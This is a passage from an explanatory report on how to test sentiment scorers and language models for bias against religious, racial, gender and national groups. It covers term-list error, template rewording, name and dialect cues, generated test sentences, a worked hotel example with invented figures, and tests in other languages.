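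Subject matter doesn't explain the whole gap, because all the models had the same prompts, yet the average gap is about 0.10 in the five base models and 0.19 in the six instruction-tuned ones. One possible reason is that instruction tuning makes models write more warmly about religion, with a smaller effect for atheism. *Llama 2* (2023) gives BOLD results for five religions but not for atheism. For the 34-billion-parameter model, average sentiment across the five rose from 0.30 in the base version to 0.53 in the chat version. The larger gap in instruction-tuned models could also reflect a real preference for religious belief.

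Weeber and colleagues found a hint of such a preference in a separate experiment with descriptions of individual people. They varied religion independently of attributes such as job and gender, and asked models how socially close they could feel to each person. Some models rated people without a religion lower than Muslims. The subject of a Wikipedia article can't explain this result, but "no religion" is not the same label as "atheist", and the question was about social distance, not sentiment.

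The original BOLD results also rest on few texts. Dhamala and colleagues reported negative sentiment in 13.21% of texts about atheism, 10.39% for Islam and 1.38% for Hinduism, averaged over five model settings and Wikipedia's own sentences. Hinduism had 12 prompts, which makes 72 texts across the six sources, so 1.38% corresponds to one negative text. The atheism figure is consistent with 23 negative texts out of 174, from 29 prompts.

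BOLD allows a partial correction because every prompt has an original ending in Wikipedia that can also be scored. If a model's continuations score 0.15 lower for atheism than for Christianity, and the original endings score 0.10 lower, the model has added 0.05 to the difference already in Wikipedia. Subtracting the original difference removes much of the effect of subject matter, but it treats Wikipedia as neutral, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that BOLD may inherit Wikipedia's biases.

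A matched design is better. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) describes a test that asks models about converting from one religion to another and then about converting in the other direction. The answers differed in consistent ways even though the subject stayed the same. The paper doesn't call these differences bias, since religions vary in how open they are to new members and what they demand of them. For a sentiment scorer, the simplest matched test is a pair of sentences about a person, such as "My neighbour is an atheist" and "My neighbour is a Christian".

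### How many terms a test needs

The choice of words adds an error that a tester can estimate. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the average scores of different terms for the same group. If each of two groups has *k* terms, chosen independently, the average for each group has a variance of *s*²/*k*. Subtracting one average from the other adds the variances, so the standard error of the score gap from term choice alone is:

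standard error = *s* × √(2/*k*)

The disability results give a rough value for *s*. Each category has two scores for the same group, one for each kind of phrase. The average squared difference between them is about 0.0067. For two independent terms this should equal 2*s*², so *s* is about 0.06. The value for single terms may be higher, because many of the scores are averages over several phrases. It may be lower for lists without insults.

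With *s* = 0.06, the standard error is 0.085 for one term per group and 0.028 for nine. Suppose the true gap between two groups is 0.05. If many testers each picked one term per group at random, about 28% would find a gap in the wrong direction. With nine terms per group, about 4% would. A gap of 0.05 would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only with at least twelve terms per group.

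Adding templates does not reduce the error. If the scorer dislikes the word "homosexual", it will tend to do so in every sentence, and 600 templates will only measure that dislike more precisely. Templates reduce a different error, which arises because the gap varies from one sentence to another. If this variation has a standard deviation of *g* and there are *m* templates, the two errors combine as follows:

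total standard error = √(2*s*²/*k* + *g*²/*m*)

This table uses *s* = 0.06 and an invented *g* of 0.10:

| Terms per group | Templates | Error from terms | Error from templates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.085 | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.085 | 0.013 | 0.086 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| 9 | 60 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.031 |

A test that puts nine terms in seven templates has 63 sentences per group, about as many as the 60 in a test that puts one term in 60 templates. However, the first test has only slightly more than half the error of the second.

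The same reasoning applies to very large test sets. *I'm sorry to hear that* introduced *HolisticBias*, a list of nearly 600 terms across 13 attributes, which combine with templates to make over 450,000 prompts. On average, each attribute has about 46 terms and each term has about 750 prompts. That many prompts allow a precise score for each term, but how well the test supports a claim about a whole group depends on how many terms describe that group. An attribute's 46 terms may be spread over several groups, leaving only a few for each.

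If formal words score lower for both groups, matching terms by formality ("homosexual" with "heterosexual", "gay" with "straight") also removes part of the error. With a correlation of 0.5 between the matched terms, the standard error for one pair falls from 0.085 to 0.06. The mismatched pairs in RedditBias lack this advantage.

The formula assumes that the terms are a random sample of the words people use for a group. Real lists aren't random, and some groups have only three or four common names. If a tester includes all of them, there is no sampling error, but the average still depends on how each is weighted. Weighting words by how often customers use them is more sensible than counting a rare insult as much as the everyday term. If a company only wants to know how its scorer treats the word "gay", *s* is irrelevant, as long as the report's conclusions are about the word, not about gay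 people.

### Rewording the sentence around the term

Changes to the rest of the sentence matter too. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) trained RoBERTa to classify sentiment and tested it for gender bias on the seven emotion templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They then wrote 40 variants of these templates with much the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes {person} feel {emotion}" became "{person} is feeling {emotion} due to the situation".

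| | Men score higher | Women score higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Reworded templates | 28 | 1 | 11 |

Thirteen of the 40 variants gave a different result from their original. In twelve of them, the result only gained or lost statistical significance, which a small change can cause when a result is near the threshold. The other variant reversed the direction of the result. A tester who used all 40 would still have concluded that the scorer favoured men.

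The effects were larger in another test, which measured whether a language model links personality traits more closely with men or with women. With the template "{person} is {trait}", the model linked 22% of positive traits more closely with men. Replacing "is" with "was" raised the share to 67%, and replacing it with "can be described as" lowered the share to 6%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2023) also found that harmless changes such as paraphrasing could shift the results of two established bias tests, neither of which measures sentiment.

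Rewording a template changes the sentence for both groups, so any effect that is equal for both cancels out of the score gap. An effect that differs between the groups remains, but averaging over more templates reduces it. Changing one group's term affects only that group's score, so the whole effect appears in the gap unless the other group's term changes in the same way. Seshadri and colleagues varied the templates and Hutchinson and colleagues varied the terms, but they used different scorers and measures, so their results can't show whether templates or terms cause the larger error in practice. A tester can find out by varying the two separately and comparing how much the gap changes.

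### Checking whether two lists agree

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it with equivalent materials gives a similar answer, so in a bias test, two equally good lists of terms for the same groups should produce similar gaps. A tester can check this by randomly dividing each group's terms into two lists and running the test with each. Under the formula above, two testers who each use one term per group will typically get gaps that differ by about 0.12. With nine terms per group, the difference falls to about 0.04.

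For a comparison of many groups, a correlation is more useful. The tester calculates each group's effect with both lists and checks whether the groups that score low with one also score low with the other. If the true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of *v*, the expected correlation is:

reliability = *v*² / (*v*² + *s*²/*k*)

With *v* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.06, reliability is 0.31 for one term per group and 0.80 for nine. A ranking of groups based on single words would therefore be mostly noise.

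In a rough check using the published disability averages, the changes for recommended and discouraged phrases have a correlation of only 0.13 across the twelve categories. Without chronic illness, where "an invalid" dominates, the correlation is −0.22. The two lists deliberately differ in tone, so low agreement is partly expected. But a tester looking for the disabilities the scorer treats worst would get different answers from the two lists. Down's syndrome, for example, has the lowest score with the recommended phrases and nearly the highest with the discouraged ones.

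High agreement doesn't prove that a test measures the right thing. If both lists for gay people use clinical terms and both lists for straight people use everyday ones, the gaps will agree closely and share the same error. Random splitting can't reveal a fault shared by the whole list, so the tester also has to compare lists from different sources, such as the words a group's members use for themselves and the words that appear in customers' messages.

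## Clear labels and realistic signals

Even a long, well-matched list of labels covers only one way a text can reveal someone's group. A hotel guest who writes "Keisha at the front desk sorted it out" suggests the receptionist's gender and perhaps her race without naming either. Anything in a text that signals a group is a *cue*, and a label is the most explicit kind.

"The Black receptionist" leaves little doubt about which group the tester means, but few guests would write it, so a gap found with such labels may rarely arise in practice. Names, dialect and earlier conversation occur in real use, but they also reflect differences in class, region, age, topic and style. A gap found with names may therefore have a cause other than race.

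Labels and names usually describe a person mentioned in the text, whereas dialect and conversation history describe the writer. So testing whether complaints *about* Black staff get lower scores is different from testing whether complaints *by* Black customers do. Most research that compares cues is about the writer's identity.

### Four cues in 14.8 million prompts

The largest comparison comes from Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, which tests advice rather than sentiment scoring. They wrote 14,440 questions about whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to ask for, and whether something that happened to the user was illegal. The user's race and gender should not affect the answers. They then added cues for Black or white and male or female users, and ran the resulting 14.8 million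 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

| Cue | What the model gets | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | a note such as "User is a Black male" | 23 wordings |
| First name | a note such as "User name is Tyrone" | three published lists, each with 50 names per combination of race and gender |
| Dialect | the question in African American Vernacular English | translations by GPT-5 nano, checked by a native speaker |
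| Conversation history | an earlier chat by a person from the group, then the question | 50 sets of chats from each of two collections |

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much adding a cue shifted the answer. Across questions, the shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same. The correlation was only about 0.66 for the same group under different kinds of cue. The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group did.

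Different lists of names produced nearly identical shifts (correlation 0.99), and names correlated fairly well with explicit labels (0.84). The correlation with the other cues was about 0.7 for conversation history and only 0.49 for dialect.

The correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean that the models treated the groups equally. Correlation ignores constant differences, so it could still be 1 if a model recommended $2,000 less to Black users on every salary question. Adding any name or earlier conversation also changes the prompt in a similar way for both groups, which raises the correlation.

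To look for bias, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, separately for each cue in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue gave a ratio above 1 and another gave a ratio below 1, with uncertainty ranges that didn't overlap. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, the ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1.02. The direction of the gender gap also reversed between cues in eight of the nine combinations.

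A tester with only one cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues in the same cell in 23 of 71 cases for race (32.4%) and 14 of 62 for gender (22.6%).

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a test with one cue would get the direction of the difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That is too strong, because they also count a disagreement when one of the two results shows no difference. The majority they compare each cue against is also unreliable. Three of the seven or eight cues in each cell are lists of names that behave almost identically, so names have extra weight in the majority. In two of the race cells, five of the eight cues disagreed with the supposed majority.

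The differences were mostly small. All the race ratios lay between 0.92 and 1.08, and with so many prompts, even a 1% difference can be statistically significant. The study provides strong evidence that the choice of cue can reverse a small gap, but little evidence about large ones.

### How strongly each cue signals the group

In a separate step, the models had to guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "Black", "White" and "Unknown" as the options. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black":

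| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Names, Rosenman list | 11.2 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Names, Elder–Hayes list | 4.7 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Names, Tzioumis list | 4.7 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Conversation history, two collections | 0.1 and 1.7 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.0 |

A test with names or conversation history may therefore find no racial gap only because the model didn't detect race. The choice of name list alone changed GPT-5.2's rate fourfold.

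However, a cue can affect the output even if the model never names the group. OLMo 2 didn't classify any dialect prompt as Black, yet its salary recommendations for those prompts were about 8% lower than for the same questions in standard English. It may have reacted to the wording alone. Or, as Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge, a forced guess may be a poor measure of what a model has picked up.

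The dialect prompts have a weakness too, as they mix dialect grammar with informal spellings and nicknames. One of the published translations turns "I have been bruising easily" into "I been bruizin' easy". Leaving out "have" is a grammatical change, but "bruizin'" only changes the spelling, and a sentiment scorer may not recognise it. The translations also replace some city names with nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago. A low score for such a text could result from the misspelling or informality.

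### What carries over to sentiment scoring

The percentages don't carry over to sentiment analysis, because a model that gives advice has some reason to consider who is asking, whereas a sentiment scorer only has to judge the text. The method doesn't fully carry over either, because a tester who puts a conversation before a review and scores the whole text will mostly measure the conversation. Tonneau and colleagues used the word-list tool VADER only to describe their prompts, and the average score was −0.19 without a cue. With an earlier conversation in front, the average was 0.93 for one collection and 0.99 for the other, close to the maximum of 1, largely because a chatbot's replies are polite and cheerful.

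The dialect versions had the same average VADER score as the originals. This is reassuring only for tools that rely on word lists, as VADER does, because the translation left most opinion words unchanged. A trained scorer, which learns from whole sentences, might score them differently.

The reasoning still carries over to sentiment analysis. Cues differ in how strongly they signal a group and in what else they add to the text, and both affect any system that responds to wording. The concern is greatest for companies that prompt a general language model to score sentiment, because they use the same kind of system.

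### Other comparisons of explicit and implicit cues

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six identity cues on seven models from 2024 and 2025. Four of the cues were names or explicit labels, placed in either the user's message or the background instructions. The other two were conversations, either written by people or generated by a language model. For each cue, the researchers compared groups by age, gender and race on eight tasks, which gave 24 comparisons. Explicit labels in the user's message led to significant differences between groups in 20 of the 24, conversations written by people in nine, and names in the background instructions in only one.

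The direction of the difference sometimes changed too. On two tasks, results were higher for Black users than for white users when the cue was a conversation history, and lower when it was an explicit label. In one of these tasks, the closest in the study to sentiment analysis, the models wrote texts on political issues and another model rated how negative each text was towards its subject. The evidence from that task is weak, because only 3 of the 18 combinations of cue and attribute showed any significant difference.

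Weeber and colleagues' correlations between cues, which ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, do not necessarily contradict Tonneau and colleagues, because they compare the answers themselves rather than the shifts caused by the cue. A surgeon gets a higher salary recommendation than a cashier under any cue, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

They used only five names or five conversations per group, yet their significance test counted every response as a separate observation, so one odd conversation can look like a difference between groups. Conversations vary a great deal, as Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They added questions to the end of thousands of real conversations and compared the advice from three models. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged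 about $360, while the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000.

The topic of the conversation predicted the advice best. Llama's salary recommendations were higher after chats about luxury travel and lower after ones about job hunting or a tight budget. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of age, gender and other group features fell by a median of just 14%.

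In an earlier study with the same method, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that in some subject areas, models responded differently to Black and white users on more than half of the questions, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues found that even the most distant groups got different answers to at most 2.5 questions in 50. These findings can both be true because Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of a "yes", which can shift without changing the answer, and for medicine and law they chose the questions on which the models were least certain.

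Names can also make a model's writing less stereotyped. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models describe themselves as people from various groups. The prompt either named the group, as in "a Hispanic woman", or gave a title and surname, as in "Ms. Hernandez". All five models used fewer words typical of one group when the prompt gave a surname. In one format, Gemma 3 27B wrote 69.5% of its descriptions of Hispanic people in a language other than English after an explicit label, and none after a surname. Lutz and colleagues see names as a promising way to reduce stereotypes, but a surname may simply be a weaker signal, so that the models were often describing a person of no particular group.

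### What names signal besides race

Researchers who send out fictitious job applications have long known that a first name conveys class as well as race. Some names are more common in poorer families, so a low sentiment score for "Tyquan" could reflect either. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has this problem too.

The lists in the study by Tonneau and colleagues show how much else comes along:

- *Religion and family origin.* The "white" names include Yitzchok, Niamh and Patryk, which suggest Jewish, Irish and Polish families. The "Black" names include Mohammad and Fatou.
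- *Age.* One list has Bessie, Hattie and Mamie for Black women but Alyse and Krysta for white women, so the Black women sound a generation or two older.
- *Other meanings.* Prince, Major, Ivory and Patience are on the lists of Black names, and Grant, Dawn and Amber are on the lists of white ones. A scorer that counts positive words may reward "Patience" for being a virtue.

A tester can make the racial signal stronger by choosing only names that belong almost entirely to one group. Weeber and colleagues used a name only if at least 90% of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter records belonged to the group. But this excludes names that Black and white people share, such as Michael, so the test covers only part of each group. The researchers found no suitable names for non-binary people and used unisex names instead, which most readers would not take as a sign that someone is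 non-binary.

Surnames have different problems. One model turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", which was meant to signal a Black American, into a history enthusiast from Paris.

### Swapping terms in realistic sentences

Testers can also put an explicit label in a more natural sentence. Researchers have done this by swapping age words in blog posts and disability phrases in Reddit comments. Real text contains wording that no tester would think of, but those swaps showed that the rest of the sentence may fit only the person it originally described.

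Kardkovács and colleagues had language models write the sentences instead. The tester gives their system, BTC-SAM, an attribute and a list of groups. It then works in stages:

1. A language model lists traits and activities stereotypically linked with each group, such as "leader" for men and "nurturer" for women.
2. It writes sentences about people from the group with these traits.
3. It rewrites each sentence for every other group on the list.
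4. It varies the original sentences by changing words, restructuring them or moving to new topics, and then repeats the swap.

If the rewritten sentence is identical to the original, the sentence probably never mentioned the group, so the system discards it. Between 78% and 93% of the first sentences were positive, so the instructions for changing words also include using opposites and negations.

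With GPT-3.5, this produced 5,898 test cases containing 23,562 sentences, with an average of 22 words per sentence compared with 7 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Kardkovács and colleagues ran them on 14 sentiment models and counted a case as failed if any two versions got different labels or clearly different scores. They compared the failure rates with those for the Equity Evaluation Corpus, CrowS-Pairs (the crowdsourced stereotypes) and BiasTestGPT, an earlier set of sentences by ChatGPT:

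| Attribute | Groups in BTC-SAM | Equity Evaluation Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | BiasTestGPT | BTC-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | – | 13.1% | 4% | 11.0% |
| Disability | 4 | – | 31.4% | – | 20.5% |
| Gender | 2 | 4.7% | 13.4% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Nationality | 5 | – | 11.2% | – | 14.4% |
| Race | 5 | 7.2% | 12.9% | 5% | 11.2% |
| Religion | 4 | – | 12.2% | – | 17.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | – | 20.0% | – | 17.2% |

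BTC-SAM had more failures than the Equity Evaluation Corpus and BiasTestGPT wherever they overlapped, but more than CrowS-Pairs only on nationality and religion. Even there, the comparison is uneven because a BTC-SAM case can have more chances to fail. A nationality case can have five versions, which form ten pairs, and a difference within any pair counts as a failure, while a CrowS-Pairs case has only one pair.

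A higher failure rate isn't necessarily better either. It ignores direction, so a scorer that reacts erratically to any change of wording will fail many cases without disadvantaging any group. Bad swaps raise the rate too. All of these published examples failed on more than one model:

| Original | Swapped version | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| a blind student makes "tactile paintings" | an autistic student makes "vibrant paintings" | "vibrant" is praise |
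| a pastor enjoys soup at a church's Ramadan celebration | an imam enjoys biryani at a mosque's | only the second version makes sense |
| a halal deli in New York is famous for its biryani | a halal deli in Manhattan is famous for its soup | the food and the place, but not the religion |
| a gay man promotes organic food | a heterosexual woman promotes organic food | gender as well as orientation |

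Other mistakes came from the labels. When asked for sentences about "straight" people, the model wrote about a strict teacher and a boy who went straight to basketball practice. It also turned a Christian Sunday school into a Muslim "Friday school". Automatic filtering and manual checks removed many bad cases, but the examples in the table were not removed. The published counts of discarded cases also don't add up.

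On average, 118 of the original sentences failed per model, and the reworded versions exposed about 58 failures that the originals had missed. For example, some models scored "he" and "she" alike in a sentence about an extremely competitive person, but not in one about a person who "wasn't competitive at all". Part of this increase comes from running more tests, since each original sentence had several variants.

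It is safer to have a language model write varied sentences with a marked slot and then use a program to fill in the identity terms, so that nothing else changes. People still need to check that each sentence makes sense for every group.

### A worked procedure

Suppose a US hotel chain runs a sentiment scorer on guest reviews and bases each employee's bonus on the average score of the reviews that mention them. The chain wants to know whether the scorer disadvantages Black staff. The figures in this example are invented.

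The tester first writes down the use case and the question, which is whether reviews get lower scores when the employee is Black than when the employee is white. The main measure is the score gap because bonuses depend on averages. The guest's dialect is relevant to a different question, so the tester checks it separately.

Next, the tester lists candidate terms, starting with the chain's own reviews. Of 10,000 reviews that mention staff, 3,800 give a first name and only 40 mention race, so first names are the main cue. The tester adds "Black", "African American" and "white" as explicit labels.

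The tester then checks what each term means in context. "Black" clearly describes a person in "the Black receptionist", but "white" in "the white jacket guy" may describe the jacket. The tester also removes names that are ordinary words, such as Patience and Grant, and names that guests use for something else, such as Ebony if that is also the name of the hotel bar.

To find out how strongly each name signals the group, the tester shows readers sentences such as "Jermaine carried our bags" and asks them to guess the employee's race. The readers also guess age, education and religion, and the tester keeps sets of names that differ mainly in race. Let *a* be the share of readers who answer "Black" for the Black names and *b* the share who do so for the white names. If the scorer recognises the group about as often as readers do, then roughly:

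measured gap = (*a* − *b*) × gap when the group is certain + effect of everything else the names signal

With *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.05, a gap of 0.05 for employees whose race is certain would shrink to 0.035. Dividing the measured gap by 0.7 to correct for this would be wrong, because it would also enlarge the effect of class or age. If the scorer is a prompted language model, the tester can ask it for the same guesses, but the OLMo 2 result shows that a model can react to a cue without naming the group.

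For the main test, the tester takes several hundred real reviews that name an employee and uses a program to swap the names, after checking that pronouns and other details still fit. Names are the easiest cue to swap because guests already use them. The tester uses 20 names per group to limit the error from the choice of names. The tester also makes versions of the same reviews with explicit labels and versions that mention no group.

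Finally, the tester reports every cue separately. A positive gap means a lower score for the text with the Black cue:

| Comparison | Readers who recognised the group | Score gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically Black and typically white first names | 75% and 80% | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| "Black receptionist" and "white receptionist" | 100% and 100% | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| "Black receptionist" and "receptionist" | 100% and – | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
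| Guest writes in African American or standard English | 60% and – | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The result for names matters most here because names are what guests write. Keisha's bonus is smaller than Heather's for the same work whether the scorer reacts to race or to class, and the chain has a problem to fix either way. The cause matters more for choosing how to fix it and for any general claim about race.

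A tester who compared only "Black" with "white" would have found no clear gap, perhaps because "white" is marked. The dialect result is about guests, so it doesn't affect the conclusion about staff, but it deserves a separate investigation. Averaging all four gaps would give 0.045, which wouldn't help answer any of these questions.

### Does testing many cues invite selective reporting?

Testing more cues gives a tester more results to choose from. If a scorer has no bias and a tester tries seven independent cues at the usual 5% level, there is a 30% chance that at least one will show a significant gap. A critic could publish only that cue, while a vendor could publish only the cue with the smallest gap. Where cues show gaps in opposite directions, as in most cells of the advice study, each side could find results to support its case.

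But using a single cue doesn't prevent this, because somebody still has to choose it, and readers can't tell whether the tester tried others first. Testing several cues makes the problem visible if the tester publishes all the results. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue's result and the range across cues, not one pooled figure. Pooling would also hide a choice about weights. With three lists of names and one dialect, names would count three times as much as the dialect.

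The tester can remove most of the remaining freedom by fixing the cues, the main comparison and the measure before scoring anything. In the hotel example, the main comparison should use first names, because guests use them in reviews far more often than labels. The other cues can help explain the result but can't replace it. A tester who wants to draw conclusions from each of them should use a stricter significance level.

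This doesn't stop a vendor from running private trials and then claiming to have chosen the mildest cue in advance. An outside tester, or a set of names the vendor hasn't seen, is a better safeguard. The range across cues, like the range across groups, tends to widen as more are included, so it should be reported with the number of cues and the uncertainty of each result.

A single cue can still be useful when a company wants to track one scorer over time. Testing the scorer with the same names in the same reviews after every update will show whether the gap has changed, but not how the scorer treats the group in general.

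## Group labels in other languages and countries

Even a correct translation of an English word list can make a bad test. Words with about the same meaning can differ in tone. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) gives the example of "foreigner" and the more negative Japanese word *gaijin*. Many languages also have grammar that English lacks, and each country has its own minorities and default group.

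### What grammar does to a swap

"I am emotional" and its Dutch translation, "Ik ben emotioneel", stay the same whoever says them, but in Slovak a woman says "Som emotívna" and a man says "Som emotívny". This example comes from the instructions for translators in *EuroGEST* (2025), a test for gender stereotypes in language models. Labels for other groups cause the same problem. To translate "My neighbour is an atheist" into Spanish, a translator has to decide whether the neighbour is a man ("Mi vecino es ateo") or a woman ("Mi vecina es atea"). If the translator always chooses the masculine form, the test measures religious bias only towards men. "Persona" avoids this because it is grammatically feminine but can refer to anyone, though "una persona atea" is stiffer than what most people would write.

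Bengali pronouns and verbs are the same for men and women, so swapping "he" for "she" can't produce a counterfactual pair. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) used sentences that either name the gender directly or signal it through personal names or words for relatives.

Grammar can also reveal the answer to a test question. After "Ella es" ("She is"), Spanish requires the feminine *ingeniera* ("engineer"), so a model can choose the right form without relying on a stereotype. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, left both the pronoun and the job blank, so the model had to choose between "Él/ingeniero" and "Ella/ingeniera", which are equally grammatical.

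Some testers drop sentences in which the group label is hard to swap. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) starts from 304 stereotypes translated into 16 languages. It discards those whose wording depends on the group, such as a claim about working women that contains the word "mothers", and those that don't put the group first. This leaves 194 stereotypes in English, 186 in Russian, 166 in Spanish and 158 in Chinese. The remaining swaps are cleaner, but comparisons between languages may rest on partly different sentences.

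### Tests built with native speakers

*Bias Beyond English* extended the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German in 2023. The researchers translated the templates with native speakers and changed whatever sounded unnatural. The German templates needed endings for gender and case. In Spanish, some emotions only go with "to be" and others only with "to have". Chinese has no gender or case endings, but "found himself in a … situation" became "was in a … situation" because Chinese uses reflexive pronouns differently. Working out the process took about a week, and translating took only about four hours per language. The researchers then read 200 sentences in each language, corrected the templates and repeated the check.

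The researchers looked for local sources in each language instead of translating the list of groups. For German and Japanese, they took terms for minorities from government data, campaign groups and research on each society, so the German test covers Turks and the Japanese test covers Koreans. For Spanish, they compared first names typical of migrants with other first names. The name lists are based on a study of the prestige that 40 university-educated people attached to 60 names, so a low score may reflect class as much as migration. For Chinese, the researchers found no comparable source and tested only gender.

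The scorers were trained on Amazon reviews and rated each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The bias figure is the average score for men or the majority minus the average for women or the minority, so it can range from −4 to 4. Very different faults can produce the same figure. A scorer would get 0.12 if it took one point off 12 of every 100 sentences about a minority, or if it lowered three of every 100 from 5 to 1.

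The researchers compared a simple word-counting classifier with a version of BERT for each language and, except in Spanish, a smaller "distilled" BERT. The simple classifier was the most biased in every language, on gender as well as on race or migration. The gender bias was often against men. When a sentence named a minority, the simple classifier often changed its rating from neutral to very negative in Japanese, and from very positive to very negative in German. The BERT models made many smaller changes, such as from neutral to negative in German.

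The word counter is consistent because, like the word lists in the age tests, it shifts every sentence's score by the same amount after a given swap. It was also a poor classifier, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.38 in Japanese, compared with 0.62 for BERT. English models tended to be less biased than the others, but they were also the most accurate, so comparing languages partly means comparing classifiers of different accuracy.

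### "Dem Türken" and "ihm"

For race and migration, the researchers usually left the majority group unnamed because of markedness, the tendency to name a group only when it differs from the assumed default. In German, they compared "Das Gespräch mit ihm war irritierend" ("The conversation with him was irritating") with the same sentence using "dem Türken" ("the Turk") instead of "ihm" ("him"). They avoided "the German" because it is an odd way to refer to someone in a German review.

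Replacing "ihm" ("him") with "dem Türken" ("the Turk") changes a pronoun to a noun. "Ihm" can also refer to a thing whose German name is masculine, such as a vacuum cleaner, so it appears in both praise and complaints in the product reviews used to train some scorers. "Dem Türken" reduces a man to his nationality, which can sound hostile, and a fair reader might rate the writer's attitude as more negative for that reason alone. The case ending also makes "Türken" identical to the plural, so a scorer that counts words treats one man the same as Turks in general.

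The Japanese example is a closer match because it replaces "that person" (*sono hito*) with "Korean person" (*kankokujin*), and both are nouns. But the swap drops *sono* ("that"), and Japanese nouns rarely show whether they are plural, so the sentence with *kankokujin* can also be about talking with Koreans in general. Writing *sono kankokujin* would fix this.

In German, a tester can separate the effects with two more versions. *Kollege* (colleague) and *Däne* (Dane) take the same endings as *Türke*, so all three fit the sentence in the same way. These average scores on the 1 to 5 scale are invented:

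| Person in the sentence | Average score | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ihm (him) | 3.10 | – |
| dem Kollegen (the colleague) | 3.04 | pronoun to noun |
| dem Dänen (the Dane) | 2.96 | a nationality appears |
| dem Türken (the Turk) | 2.90 | Danish to Turkish |

The original pair would show a gap of 0.20. Only 0.06 of it comes from the man being Turkish rather than Danish.

This weakness also affects a broader claim from the follow-up by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which used the same test sentences and found racial bias to be more common and usually larger than gender bias. On average, the racial bias never favoured the minority. But the gender pairs use matching words, such as "ihm" and "ihr" ("her"), while the German and Japanese race pairs compare a named group with an unnamed one. Some of the apparent racial bias could come from that difference. The difference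 can't explain all of the bias, because the English and Spanish tests used names for both groups, and there too the average never favoured the minority.

The follow-up study covered sentiment scorers that use training data from other languages. Where labelled reviews are scarce, a company can take a model trained on text in many languages, train it further on English reviews and use it in Japanese, for example, without further training on Japanese reviews. Such scorers were usually at least as biased as those built for one language. For gender, the result depended on grammar. Models trained on many languages had more gender bias than single-language models in English, Chinese and Japanese, but less in Spanish and German, where more words have to match a person's gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this pattern, which makes it more convincing, although five languages is a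 small sample.

### The same groups in five languages

In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023), Levy, John and colleagues kept the test as similar as possible in English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew. They adapted templates from Czarnowska and colleagues, hired human translators and had other native speakers check the translations. They also made every subject explicitly male or female, as in "Everyone hates Jewish women", so that translators didn't have to guess the gender. But each sentence then names two attributes, and scores for "Jewish women" and "Jewish men" may not match the score for "Jewish people".

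One study translated an English list of groups, counted the terms in each language's Wikipedia and kept the most frequent groups that the languages had in common. This makes the languages comparable but excludes any group that matters in only one country. Even the Chinese and Hebrew tests use American race labels (white, Hispanic, Black, Asian and African American).

Levy and colleagues tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and used the probability of "positive" as the score. They compared each group's score with the average for its attribute.

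"Black" scored below average in all five languages, with both models and for both sexes. Outside Hebrew, the difference ranged from 0.002 to 0.15 and was always largest in Chinese. The Chinese term contains the word for "person", so the colour meaning is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores. "African American" scored relatively high, although it describes many of the same people.

No religious group scored high or low in every language, but in English, Spanish, Chinese and Italian, the majority religion scored higher than the others, by 0.009 to 0.119. Levy and colleagues see this as favouritism towards the dominant culture. However, they defined the majority religion as the one that appears most often in that language's Wikipedia (Buddhism for Chinese, Christianity for the other three), so the models may just give higher scores to familiar words.

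Nationalities scored above average in their own official language. This table gives XLM-R's differences from the average for sentences about women:

| Nationality | English | Spanish | Chinese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Chinese | −0.029 | −0.050 | 0.006 | −0.051 |
| Indian | 0.001 | −0.051 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
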